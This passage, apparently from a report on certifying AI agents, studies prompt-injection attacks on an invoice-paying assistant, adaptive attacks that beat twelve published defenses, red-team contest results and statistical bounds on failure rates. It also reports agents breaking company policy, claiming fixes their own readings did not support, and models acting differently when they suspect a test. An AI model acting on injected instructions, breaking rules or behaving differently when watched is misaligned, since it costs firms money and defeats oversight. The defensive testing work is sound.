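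Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS with GPT-4o-mini on 320 attacks written to fit the surrounding task. ARGUS cut the attack success rate from 28.8 to 3.8 percent, though the rate was 5.9 percent when people who knew the design rewrote the attacks to get past it. Completion without attacks fell from 92.5 to 87.5 percent, or about two tasks on a benchmark with only 40 different user tasks. Under attack, the agent with ARGUS completed 34.1 percent of tasks, slightly fewer than without it. An assistant with that record would fail the joint claim even though most attacks on it failed. ARGUS is also weaker evidence for a design argument than CaMeL or FIDES, because it relies on language models for its main judgments, and they can be fooled.

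The separation-of-duties study tested agents that run commands on a computer. Across Jing's 313 test cases, 98.3 percent of the workable attempts to get around the rules succeeded under direct execution, compared with 7.7 percent under the full system. The full system also blocked 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1 percent). Most of the final improvement in security came from an operating system sandbox, which restricts what a program can access. Without it, 30.8 percent of the attempts succeeded. Like the payment tool's check on accounts, the sandbox works at the point where the action takes effect, so it doesn't need to recognize every way of expressing a forbidden request.

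Instructions to the model alone were a poor substitute. Jing told three models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to ask for approval before anything dangerous, and they permitted between 89.8 and 100 percent of the attempts. These figures somewhat overstate the models' failures, because Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming the same agent might answer it.

### Can only architecture support a certificate?

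Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defenses depend on current kinds of language model. Dongol's work gives a precise reason in the case of spotlighting, a defense that marks untrusted text and tells the model not to obey it. For every way of marking the text, some possible model would follow the marked instruction anyway. A proof must therefore assume that the real model does not follow marked instructions. Testing can make this assumption more plausible, but Kolluri and colleagues point to earlier work in which adaptive attacks defeated a dozen defenses of this general kind.

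Weng and colleagues, however, argue that designs based on fixed plans fail at the tasks people most need agents for. If the user says "do what Alice asked in her email", an agent that treats the email purely as data cannot carry out the request. Pandey and colleagues add that trusting a value's source is different from knowing that the value is correct. They compared their system with a simple gate modeled on CaMeL and FIDES, using payment tasks where all the important details came from untrusted documents. The gate avoided wrong payments only by making no payments. It was bound to do badly on this test, and the invoice assistant avoids the problem by having a trusted database. But the assistant would face the same problem with a supplier that has no record on file, which is a good reason to leave new suppliers to staff.

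Training can also make a large difference. In another experiment by Pandey and colleagues, an attacker corrupted one of five documents in each of 54 payment tasks. Without protection, GPT-5.5 made a wrong payment in 72 percent of the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all of them, and Claude Opus 4.8 in none. By the rule of thumb that Pandey and colleagues use, zero failures in 54 attempts is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent, and that bound applies only to attacks like the ones they tried. Their own system allowed no wrong payments with any of the five models, but it needed several independent documents for each payment, which most firms don't have.

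Making the claim specific resolves much of this disagreement. A rule in the payment tool can establish that "No email can cause a payment to an account that is not on file." Testing cannot, because the claim covers every email anyone could write. "The assistant pays at least 98 percent of due invoices, even under attack" depends on how well the model reads invoices, so no fence or label can establish it. A certificate could also accept a measured failure rate for a small, reversible harm, such as a misleading sentence in a summary. The case for requiring an architectural guarantee is much stronger for payments, which are hard to reverse and attract determined attackers.

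## Measuring whether the agent completes its task

Evidence that the agent completes its task has to come mostly from test runs. Testers run the invoice assistant on many mornings' work, count the failures and calculate an upper limit on the true failure rate. The calculation is short, but choosing the right test cases, noticing every failure and working out how much independent evidence the runs contain are harder.

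### What the test runs must represent

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes debug testing from acceptance testing. Debug testing looks for faults that developers can remove, so it favors difficult or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing treats the system as if it were already in use and supports a claim about how often it will fail. A folder of awkward invoices is good for debugging, but the assistant's failure rate on that folder is not the rate a buyer will experience.

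The number of known faults is also a poor guide to how often a system will fail. Zhao cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

Acceptance tests should therefore follow the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the work and conditions in actual use. The distribution D in the joint claim plays this role. If P(x) is the probability of case x and f(x) is the assistant's chance of failing on it, then

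failure rate = Σ P(x) f(x)

Suppose the assistant fails on 1 percent of ordinary invoices and 20 percent of invoices for partly delivered orders. The same software would then fail on about 1.4 percent of all invoices at a firm where 2 percent are for partly delivered orders, and on 6.7 percent at a firm where 30 percent are. Testers may include extra invoices for partly delivered orders to learn more about them, as long as they then weight the results by how often such invoices occur.

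The claim also needs to state whether its success rate is for single invoices or whole mornings of work, because a buyer could easily mistake one for the other. If an assistant handles each invoice correctly 99.9 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets through a morning of 40 invoices without a mistake only 96 percent of the time.

### The exact binomial bound

Suppose testers draw n independent mornings from D and the assistant fails on x of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing x or fewer failures is

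Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to x

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound at 95 percent confidence is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5 percent. At any higher failure rate, so few failures would be even less likely. "95 percent confidence" describes the method: if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, the bound would be at or above the true rate at least 95 percent of the time.

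With no failures, the sum reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the bound is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free independent runs needed |
|---|---|
| 2 percent | 149 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

To claim fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 runs without a failure. A test plan can also allow for some failures, but it then needs more runs. Claiming a failure rate below 2 percent takes 149 runs if none fail and 236 if one does. If 10 of 1,000 runs fail, the observed failure rate is 1 percent and the upper bound on the true rate is about 1.7 percent.

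Zhang and Kang use more general bounds in *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*. In their coding tests, 14.2 percent of outputs were unsafe, and Hoeffding's inequality gave an upper bound of 17.1 percent. The exact binomial bound would be about 16 percent for the 1,200 problems they collected. General bounds are useful for graded scores, but the binomial bound is usually tighter for pass-or-fail results. They also propose using a high quantile of past scores as the limit. This doesn't bound a failure rate when every score is 0 or 1, because the quantile must also be 0 or 1.

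Testers should fix the number of runs and the pass mark in advance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, and reporting rule compliance separately instead of folding it into one score. An assistant that fails on 2 percent of mornings has about a 5 percent chance of passing the 149-run test. If its developer retests it 20 times, making only trivial changes that don't improve it, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 64 percent.

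### How far testing can go

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined what testing can establish about very low failure rates, such as the one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours used as a limit for civil aircraft. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees the software run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is then

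t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. For an even chance of 10⁹ more failure-free hours, the assessor would need to have already observed 10⁹ of them, which is more than 100,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that better statistics could not make up for this lack of evidence.

Fixing faults during testing doesn't help much either. In data from a command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, but the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fix prevents fewer failures. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Changing an agent's prompt creates a new deployment, so the count of failure-free runs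 should restart from zero.

The invoice assistant doesn't need aircraft-level reliability. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and even that would be a demanding target for office work. A firm would need about 120 years to collect 30,000 real mornings, but it could afford to simulate them. At $0.80 each, the average cost of an airline task in the SOTERIA experiments with Claude Opus 4.6, the simulations would cost $24,000.

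Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, which made it more important that assessors could trust the test equipment and the check used to determine what counts as a failure. They also wrote that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence available, rejecting the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit.

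Both doubts apply to simulated invoices. If a program generates 30,000 emails from 50 templates, the test may never include the layout that confuses the assistant. If the outcome check misses a fraction m of failures at random, the testers must divide their bound by 1 − m, so missing half of all failures doubles the bound.

Very large tests work best where a program can write the questions and mark the answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested language models on up to a million mathematics questions per template. One configuration of gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254 percent of the questions from one template. Where a model never failed, the upper bound on its failure rate was 0.00053 percent. Nobody has a comparably large set of realistic office tasks with reliable answers.

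### Adding earlier evidence

An assessor usually has some belief about an agent's failure rate before testing it. Bayesian methods represent this belief as a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. A common choice is a Beta(α, β) prior. After f failures in n runs, it becomes Beta(α + f, β + n − f), with an average failure rate of (α + f) / (α + β + n). The prior therefore acts like α + β earlier runs, α of which failed.

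An assessor may choose a prior that makes the agent look too reliable. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) reduces this risk for language-model agents by repeating the calculation with a set of priors and reporting the range of average failure rates. The range shows how much the choice of prior affects the result, but it doesn't include the uncertainty from the limited number of tests.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* is stricter. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favorable prior consistent with them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives a general solution for the probability of future failure-free operation.

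Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that the invoice assistant fails on no more than 1 morning in 10,000, and has no view about the other 10 percent. The assistant then completes 1,000 test mornings without failing. By Salako and Muhammad's formula, the probability that it completes another 1,000 without failing is at least 88 percent. The least favorable prior puts the remaining 10 percent of belief on a failure rate of about 8 in 10,000, because an assistant with that rate has a fair chance of passing the test and then failing later.

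This is much better than the even chance that an assessor with no prior opinion would get. But the assessor who reached this figure could have claimed 81 percent before running any tests, so most of the confidence came from the prior. The prior therefore needs its own evidence, such as long use of the same software elsewhere. A developer's good record is weaker evidence than it may seem. Even if all ten of a developer's previous products met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 formula gives the next one only an 11 in 12 chance of doing so, for an assessor who starts with no opinion.

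Salako and Muhammad also report earlier findings that small departures from independence between tests can change the result significantly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the conservative approach to that problem.

### Failures that the outcome check misses

All these calculations take the count of failures as given. Huang's study of customer-service runs shows how far that count can depend on the checks. The 456 runs came from a published telecom benchmark with 114 tasks and four attempts at each. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, and another language model played the customer. Huang added three further checks to the benchmark's own outcome check:

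| Check | What it examines | Runs flagged | Total flagged so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | The final state and any required actions | 231 | 231 |
| Rule checker | The whole record, against 19 rules from the company's policy | 338 | 391 |
| Support check | Whether the agent's own readings justified a data sale or a claim to have fixed the fault | 117 | 401 |
| Monitor | Patterns in the run so far that resemble earlier failures | 183 | 407 |

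In the run mentioned earlier, the customer had just paid an overdue bill, and the agent restored their phone line even though it had read that the line's contract had ended. The agent then transferred the customer to a human. The outcome check required only the transfer, so it scored the run as a complete success. The agent restored the line in 30 of the 32 runs that contained a record of an ended contract, and the benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes.

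The support check found a different kind of error. In one run, the agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer that there was plenty left, and then sold another gigabyte for $2. The agent had checked the usage and the price, and the sale was below the size limit, so the agent broke none of the written rules. The outcome check also failed this run, but it passed 71 of the 117 runs that the support check flagged.

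The monitor, which Huang trained on the outcome check's verdicts, added little. It detected 161 of the 231 outcome failures but none of the 30 forbidden restorations. The six runs that only the monitor flagged could be false alarms. An assessor also cannot count the remaining 49 runs as compliant, since each check covers only particular kinds of failure.

Huang also proved why a low rate of outcome failures cannot establish a low rate of rule violations. Let V be the event that a run breaks a rule, F the event that it fails the outcome check, and B the event that it breaks a rule but passes the outcome check. Every violation falls under either F or B, so

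Pr(V) ≤ Pr(F) + Pr(B)

A bound on Pr(F) alone gives no useful bound on Pr(V), because an agent could pass every outcome check and still break a rule every time. Running the same outcome check on more tasks does not measure B, so the testers have to measure it separately.

B was large in the telecom runs. Of the 225 runs that passed the outcome check, 160 broke at least one of the 19 rules, so only 65 of the 456 runs, or 14 percent, passed the check and followed every rule. That figure is somewhat unfair to the agent, because four of the rules depend on details of the fault that the agent never saw. But a certificate based on the benchmark's 49 percent success rate would be hard to defend.

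### Why 456 runs are not 456 tests

One telecom rule allows the agent at most one tool call per message. The rule applied to all 456 runs, and the agent never broke it. With n = 456, the zero-failure formula puts the upper bound on the violation rate at about 0.65 percent (Huang reports 0.66). Huang instead adopts the bound of 2.6 percent that comes from using n = 114, the number of different tasks.

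Four attempts at the same task resemble one another. All four may fail because of the same difficulty in the task, and four successes on a task without such a difficulty are little evidence of how the agent would do on other tasks. The smaller number comes from counting each group of four attempts as one test.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the corresponding formula for an average success rate. If testers run each of M tasks N times, the variance of the average is

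(τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)] / N) / M

Here ρ is the agent's chance of success on a task, τ² is the variance of ρ between tasks, and E means the average over tasks. More attempts per task shrink only the second term, so τ²/M remains even with unlimited attempts because the testers have seen only M tasks. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the average success rate was 48 percent. The standard error was 7.3 percentage points when Milletarì and Kundu calculated it correctly, and 2.5 when they treated all 400 attempts as separate tasks.

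Whether to count attempts or cases depends on what the certificate claims. If it covers a fixed list of cases and the testers have tried every one, repeated attempts improve the estimate, because no unseen cases remain. A firm with forty regular suppliers comes close to this if their invoices rarely change. If the certificate must also cover unfamiliar suppliers, the forty suppliers provide at most forty independent tests of how the assistant handles a new one. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 7.2 percent. The 114 telecom tasks and these suppliers support a claim about other cases only if they are a fair sample of those cases.

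### What current agents achieve

Repeated attempts at the same task measure how consistent an agent is. *Pass^k* is the probability that the agent succeeds in all of k attempts, and *pass@k* is the probability that it succeeds in at least one. For a task with success probability ρ, pass^k is ρᵏ and pass@k is 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ. A buyer who wants invoices paid every week needs a high pass^k. Pass@k matters only if something can recognize a successful attempt and discard the others before any payment goes out.

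Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Programs checked the final records for wrong, missing or extra changes. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, at 66.5 percent of attempts, and solved 47.5 percent of the tasks in all 20 attempts, a measure called pass^20. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, succeeded in 57.4 percent of attempts, but its pass^20 was only 17.6 percent. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4 percent of the tasks at least once but only 10.9 percent every time.

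If Opus 5 had the same 66.5 percent chance of success on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on about 0.03 percent of them. Its actual score means that it does nearly half the tasks dependably and that most of its failures are on the rest. A developer could use such results to narrow the certified domain to work the agent does well. The developer would have to confirm that choice with new tests, because an agent that succeeds 20 times out of 20 on a task could still have a failure rate of up to 14 percent on it.

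Results also varied by type of work. Opus 5 succeeded in 80.7 percent of attempts at retail tasks and 50.0 percent of attempts at travel bookings. The older GPT-5.4 succeeded in 68.1 percent of attempts at travel bookings. Across 14 models, Li and colleagues attributed an average of 80 percent of failures to trouble with tools. The agents often failed to recover from an error or an unsuccessful lookup, and sometimes carried on as if a failed action had worked.

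*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison for invoices. Its 50 long tasks are based on workflows at a payments company. A run succeeds only if it reaches the goal, follows the rules throughout and leaves protected records alone. Opus 5 succeeded on 64.0 percent of the tasks with one attempt at each. GPT-6 Sol averaged 61.3 percent over three attempts, and succeeded all three times on 40.0 percent of the tasks. Fifty tasks are too few to rank these two models. Opus 5 failed 18 tasks, which puts the exact upper bound on its failure rate at about 49 percent.

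The rule checks matter here too, because four runs by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached their goals and ended with enough cash in reserve but had dropped below the required minimum along the way. The strongest models, though, rarely broke the rules when they reached the goal. GPT-6 Sol reached the goal in 64.7 percent of runs, and every run in which Opus 5 reached the goal also followed the rules. This is a much better result than in the older telecom runs, although the two benchmarks check different rules. Most of these models' failures came from not finishing the task.

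Missing information explains part of the difficulty. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 43.3 percent of runs under normal conditions, 50.0 percent when Zhao and colleagues supplied the relevant documents, and 70.0 percent when the simulated customer disclosed everything at the start. An invoice assistant with a narrow job and a complete order database should therefore do better than these benchmarks suggest, but the firm can only measure how much better by testing it on its own mix of work. The assistant would need to do much better, because the claim of fewer than 2 percent failures requires 149 successful runs in a row, and an agent with a 64 percent chance of success on each run has about a 1 percent chance of completing ten in a row.

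## Testing resistance against attackers who adapt

Testers can sample mornings of the assistant's work at random and put an upper limit on how often it gets that work wrong, because suppliers don't design their invoices to make it fail. An attacker does design emails to make it fail, and can see what happens and try again with a better one. An attack success rate therefore depends on who was attacking, what they knew and how long they persisted, as well as on the model.

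Published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 range from 0.5 to 63 percent. The lowest comes from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. When they replayed 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model, 2.5 percent worked on Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which one strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, rising to 63 percent when the attacker had 100 attempts. None of these is a failure rate in the engineering sense, which would require knowing how often a given firm will face each possible attack.

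### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Even a 0.2 percent success rate per email gives an attacker a 3 percent chance of at least one success over 15 emails and an 86 percent chance over 1,000, and emails cost almost nothing to send.

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, give results for different numbers of attempts, so we can check the formula. The table below uses figures from The Decoder for Opus 4.5, from VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, and from the passage Schneier (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

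| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

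The formula's predictions are too high in every row, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack works on 10 percent of attempts in half the scenarios and never works in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is 5 percent, so the formula predicts 99 percent success after 100 attempts. The true figure is 50 percent, because the attack never works in the other half however many times it is tried.

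The Opus 5 figures are less reassuring for a buyer than they look, because an average doesn't show whether the buyer's own deployment is vulnerable. The figures are consistent with a model that is immune in about 97 percent of scenarios and fails against about 6 percent of attempts in the other 3 percent. If a firm's deployment resembled that vulnerable 3 percent, an attacker with 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

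Learning causes the opposite error. The formula assumes a constant p, so it gives too low a figure when an attacker finds a wording that works on the fiftieth attempt and can reuse it on the fifty-first. Since the size of either error is unknown in advance, a certificate should report the measured result for each number of attempts rather than extrapolate from one result.

### Twelve defenses that looked strong

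Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence of how much the tester's effort matters in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defenses with methods adapted to each one. Attack success rates had originally been reported as near zero for most of the defenses. With the adapted methods, the rate rose above 90 percent for most of the 12.

In each round of their automated attacks, a program proposes several texts, scores how close each came to the attacker's goal, selects the best and updates its approach for the next round. One version uses the target model's internal calculations, another trains a language model to write better attacks, and a third keeps and mutates the most successful texts. The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 human attackers.

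Some of the 12 defenses were for jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to misuse the model. The results for injected instructions were no better:

- **Prompt wording.** Two defenses mark out the user's task or repeat it after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both.
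- **Training.** Meta SecAlign, a model that its developers trained to resist injections, went from 2 to 96 percent.
- **Filters.** Three of the four programs that screen text for attacks let through more than 90 percent, and the fourth let through 71 percent.
- **Hidden checks.** MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON concludes that the untrusted text caused it. The search beat MELON 76 percent of the time without knowing about this check, and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge of it.

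The MELON result is a good reason for testers to give attackers the design documents. Human attackers also remain useful. On a selected set of scenarios and defenses, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. A firm relying on the search alone would have passed about three in ten of the cases that people broke.

These attackers had large computing budgets and, when attacking filters, could see the confidence score that each filter gave their text. Someone who emails the invoice assistant sees much less, although they can practice on their own copy of the filter if it is public. Nasr and colleagues studied whether each defense could be broken, but not how few resources an attacker would need. They also did not test designs such as CaMeL, so their results don't count against a payment tool that rejects unknown accounts.

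### A public competition

The competition that produced the 0.5 percent figure for Opus 4.5 was much larger. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for a share of $40,000, making about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In each scenario, a user had given the agent an ordinary task, and the attacker wrote one part of something the agent would read, such as an email or a file.

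Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tool-calling agents, the group the invoice assistant belongs to, were the most vulnerable at 4.8 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for computer use and 2.5 percent for coding. In the main rounds, attackers beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it in its reply to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16 percent of the time, but hid it in only about half of those cases. The 16 percent figure is the relevant one for the invoice assistant, because telling the user about a payment does not recover the money.

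For every model, successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of weaknesses. This is weaker evidence of remaining weaknesses than it seems, because Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates. A participant could keep scoring with slightly altered copies of one text. One template, with minimal changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

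A strong model can pass a test built from old attacks on weaker models without facing a serious attempt. In the replayed set, none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. Replayed attacks didn't always succeed even on the model they had originally beaten, so testers should run each attack several times before recording it as a failure.

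Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. This is a fair description of the attackers' knowledge, but not of their skill. The rates include beginners' failed attempts, and a few participants produced a disproportionate share of the results, so a skilled attacker with the same information would do better than the average.

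### What the developers report

The system cards allow comparison across environments. The table adds results for Fable 5, which Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, took from Anthropic's card. It also adds browser results from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and results of OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

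| Model | Environment | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |
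| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks | Average over attempts | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests, direct attacks | Average over attempts | about 0.05% |

Progress has been quick. In June 2026, Anthropic called Mythos 5's result on the Gray Swan benchmark the best yet, and in July Opus 5 lowered attackers' success rate within 15 attempts from 2.6 to 2.0 percent. Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer, had a rate of 16.5 percent.

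The environment matters at least as much as the model. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a restricted coding environment, but more than half of the attackers' campaigns succeeded against it through a graphical interface, even with safeguards on. Rankings can also change with the test. Sol was the most robust of the GPT-5.6 models on the benchmark that Schneier quotes, but the least robust in OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, behind Terra at 3.32 percent and Luna at 2.94 percent. An assessor can't infer the invoice assistant's resistance from any of these results, so the test has to use the assistant's own prompt and tools, and emails of the kind it receives.

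No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which is an impressive result. If the scenarios were a random sample of a firm's work, attacks of the tested kind could still succeed in up to 2.3 percent of scenarios, according to the exact binomial bound.

Newer models are also harder to test because they more often suspect that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behavior in real settings harder to predict. OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the card that Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A model that recognizes a staged email might treat it more warily than a real one. It is unclear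 how much this inflates resistance scores in injection tests, but testers can reduce the problem by planting attacks in copies of the firm's real mail.

### Certifying against a named attack process

A statistical certificate needs something to sample. *ToolCert*, a method from Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) in *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection*, samples whole attack campaigns. The same work also appeared as *Certifying Robustness of Agent Tool-Selection Under Adversarial Attacks*, which calls the method CATS. It concerns agents that choose from a large public collection of tools, where an attacker can publish a tool with a misleading description. One trial goes like this:

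1. The tester draws a user's request at random and picks one of several wordings of it.
2. The attacker, itself a language model, adds five tools to a pool of 300.
3. A search program shows the agent the ten tools that best match the request, and the agent chooses one.
4. If the choice is wrong, the trial ends as a failure. If it is right, the attacker sees the choice and replaces its five tools with new ones.
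5. An agent that chooses correctly in every round, up to ten, passes the trial.

Each trial produces one result, however many rounds it takes. The trials must be independent, but attempts within a trial can depend on one another in any way, so the method avoids the retry formula's assumption that attempts are independent. ToolCert uses the number of passes to calculate the exact binomial lower bound on the agent's chance of surviving a campaign.

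The small, older models in the study did badly, with the bound falling close to zero after ten rounds under two of the five kinds of attack. In a separate experiment, agents chose the right tool 91 percent of the time without an attacker and 28 percent of the time with one. Even when the right tool was guaranteed to be among the ten, agents under attack chose it only 44 percent of the time.

Yeon and colleagues call their bound a worst-case guarantee, but it is an average over the attacks that their attacker happens to write. Let Q(a) be the probability that the attack process uses attack a, and f(a) the chance that a succeeds. The tests limit the average:

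Σ Q(a) f(a) ≤ ε

The bound on the average implies only that f(a) ≤ ε / Q(a) for any single attack. If the process would generate a particular attack once in 1,000 trials, that attack could work every time without pushing the average above a 1 percent limit. Sampling cannot establish the joint claim for the invoice assistant, which covers every attack in the set A. The bound also doesn't cover a more capable attacker model, an eleventh round, requests unlike those in the sample, or an attacker who can alter the existing tools.

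Naming the attack process is still much better than reporting only a percentage, and the method also works for emails. Testers could draw 299 mornings, give a fixed attack procedure 100 attempts on each, and count a morning as failed if any attempt caused a forbidden effect or left a supplier unpaid. If no mornings failed, they could say with 95 percent confidence that this procedure would beat the assistant on fewer than 1 percent of such mornings. The 29,900 runs would cost about as much as the 30,000 simulated mornings of a large completion test, plus the cost of the attacker.

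Real attackers also learn from one morning to the next, which would make the trials dependent. One solution is to give the red team a period to study the assistant and refine its methods, then freeze those methods before the 299 trials begin. The bound then applies to an attacker who has already studied the assistant.

### Turning effort into risk

Another approach is to measure how much work an attack takes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) does this for a hypothetical assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and red-team members try to get the assistant to fulfill them. Each member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The developer adds the time attackers would lose to account bans and extrapolates the curves.

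A model then converts this time into expected harm per year:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance of success after time t, and f(t) the distribution of how long would-be attackers are willing to persist. Suppose someone makes Q requests a day. Without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days, and evading the safeguards adds E(r) days. The attacker therefore reaches the same chance of success later:

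p_after(r/Q + E(r)) = p_before(r/Q)

For example, suppose an attacker's plan needs 40 requests, made at two a day, and evading the safeguards 40 times adds 60 days. The plan then takes 80 days instead of 20. If half of would-be attackers would persist for 20 days but only a tenth would persist for 80, and the plan works only when complete, the safeguards cut the expected harm by 80 percent. Finally, the developer subtracts the harm that would occur if the assistant did not exist.

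The case also depends on a quick response. The red team keeps working after release, and the developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk approach its limit. In a simulation with example values, risk took three months to cross the limit after a new technique defeated all the safeguards.

This part fits injected instructions badly. Clymer and colleagues assume that harm takes at least two weeks of work with the assistant, and concede that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests or happen fast. One email can divert a payment in a morning. The attacker has no account to ban, and can reuse a working email against other firms. A better model for theft asks whether the attack pays:

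N · q · V > C

where N is the number of firms attacked, q the chance of success at each, V the money taken per success and C the cost of developing and sending the attack. If an attack costs $20,000, takes $5,000 each time and works on 1 percent of firms, it becomes profitable beyond 400 firms. Red-team hours can help estimate C, but a high C protects nobody if N can grow without limit. The payment rule is more effective because it reduces V to zero for diverted payments.

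Several of the procedures do transfer. Clymer and colleagues want red-team members who are more skilled than the expected attackers, are well paid for success and have no stake in the developer. They also want the developer not to train on the red team's attacks, apart from ordinary patching, because that training could make the safeguards good at stopping only the red team. The invoice assistant's expected attackers are professional fraudsters, so its red team has to be more skilled than it would if the expected attackers were novices.

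### Will agents always fall for it?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that no amount of training can remove agents' vulnerability to these attacks. They start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what it contains and on what authority it moves. An attacker can lie about any of these, for example by claiming that a manager has already approved a request, and the agent's action would be right if the claim were true.

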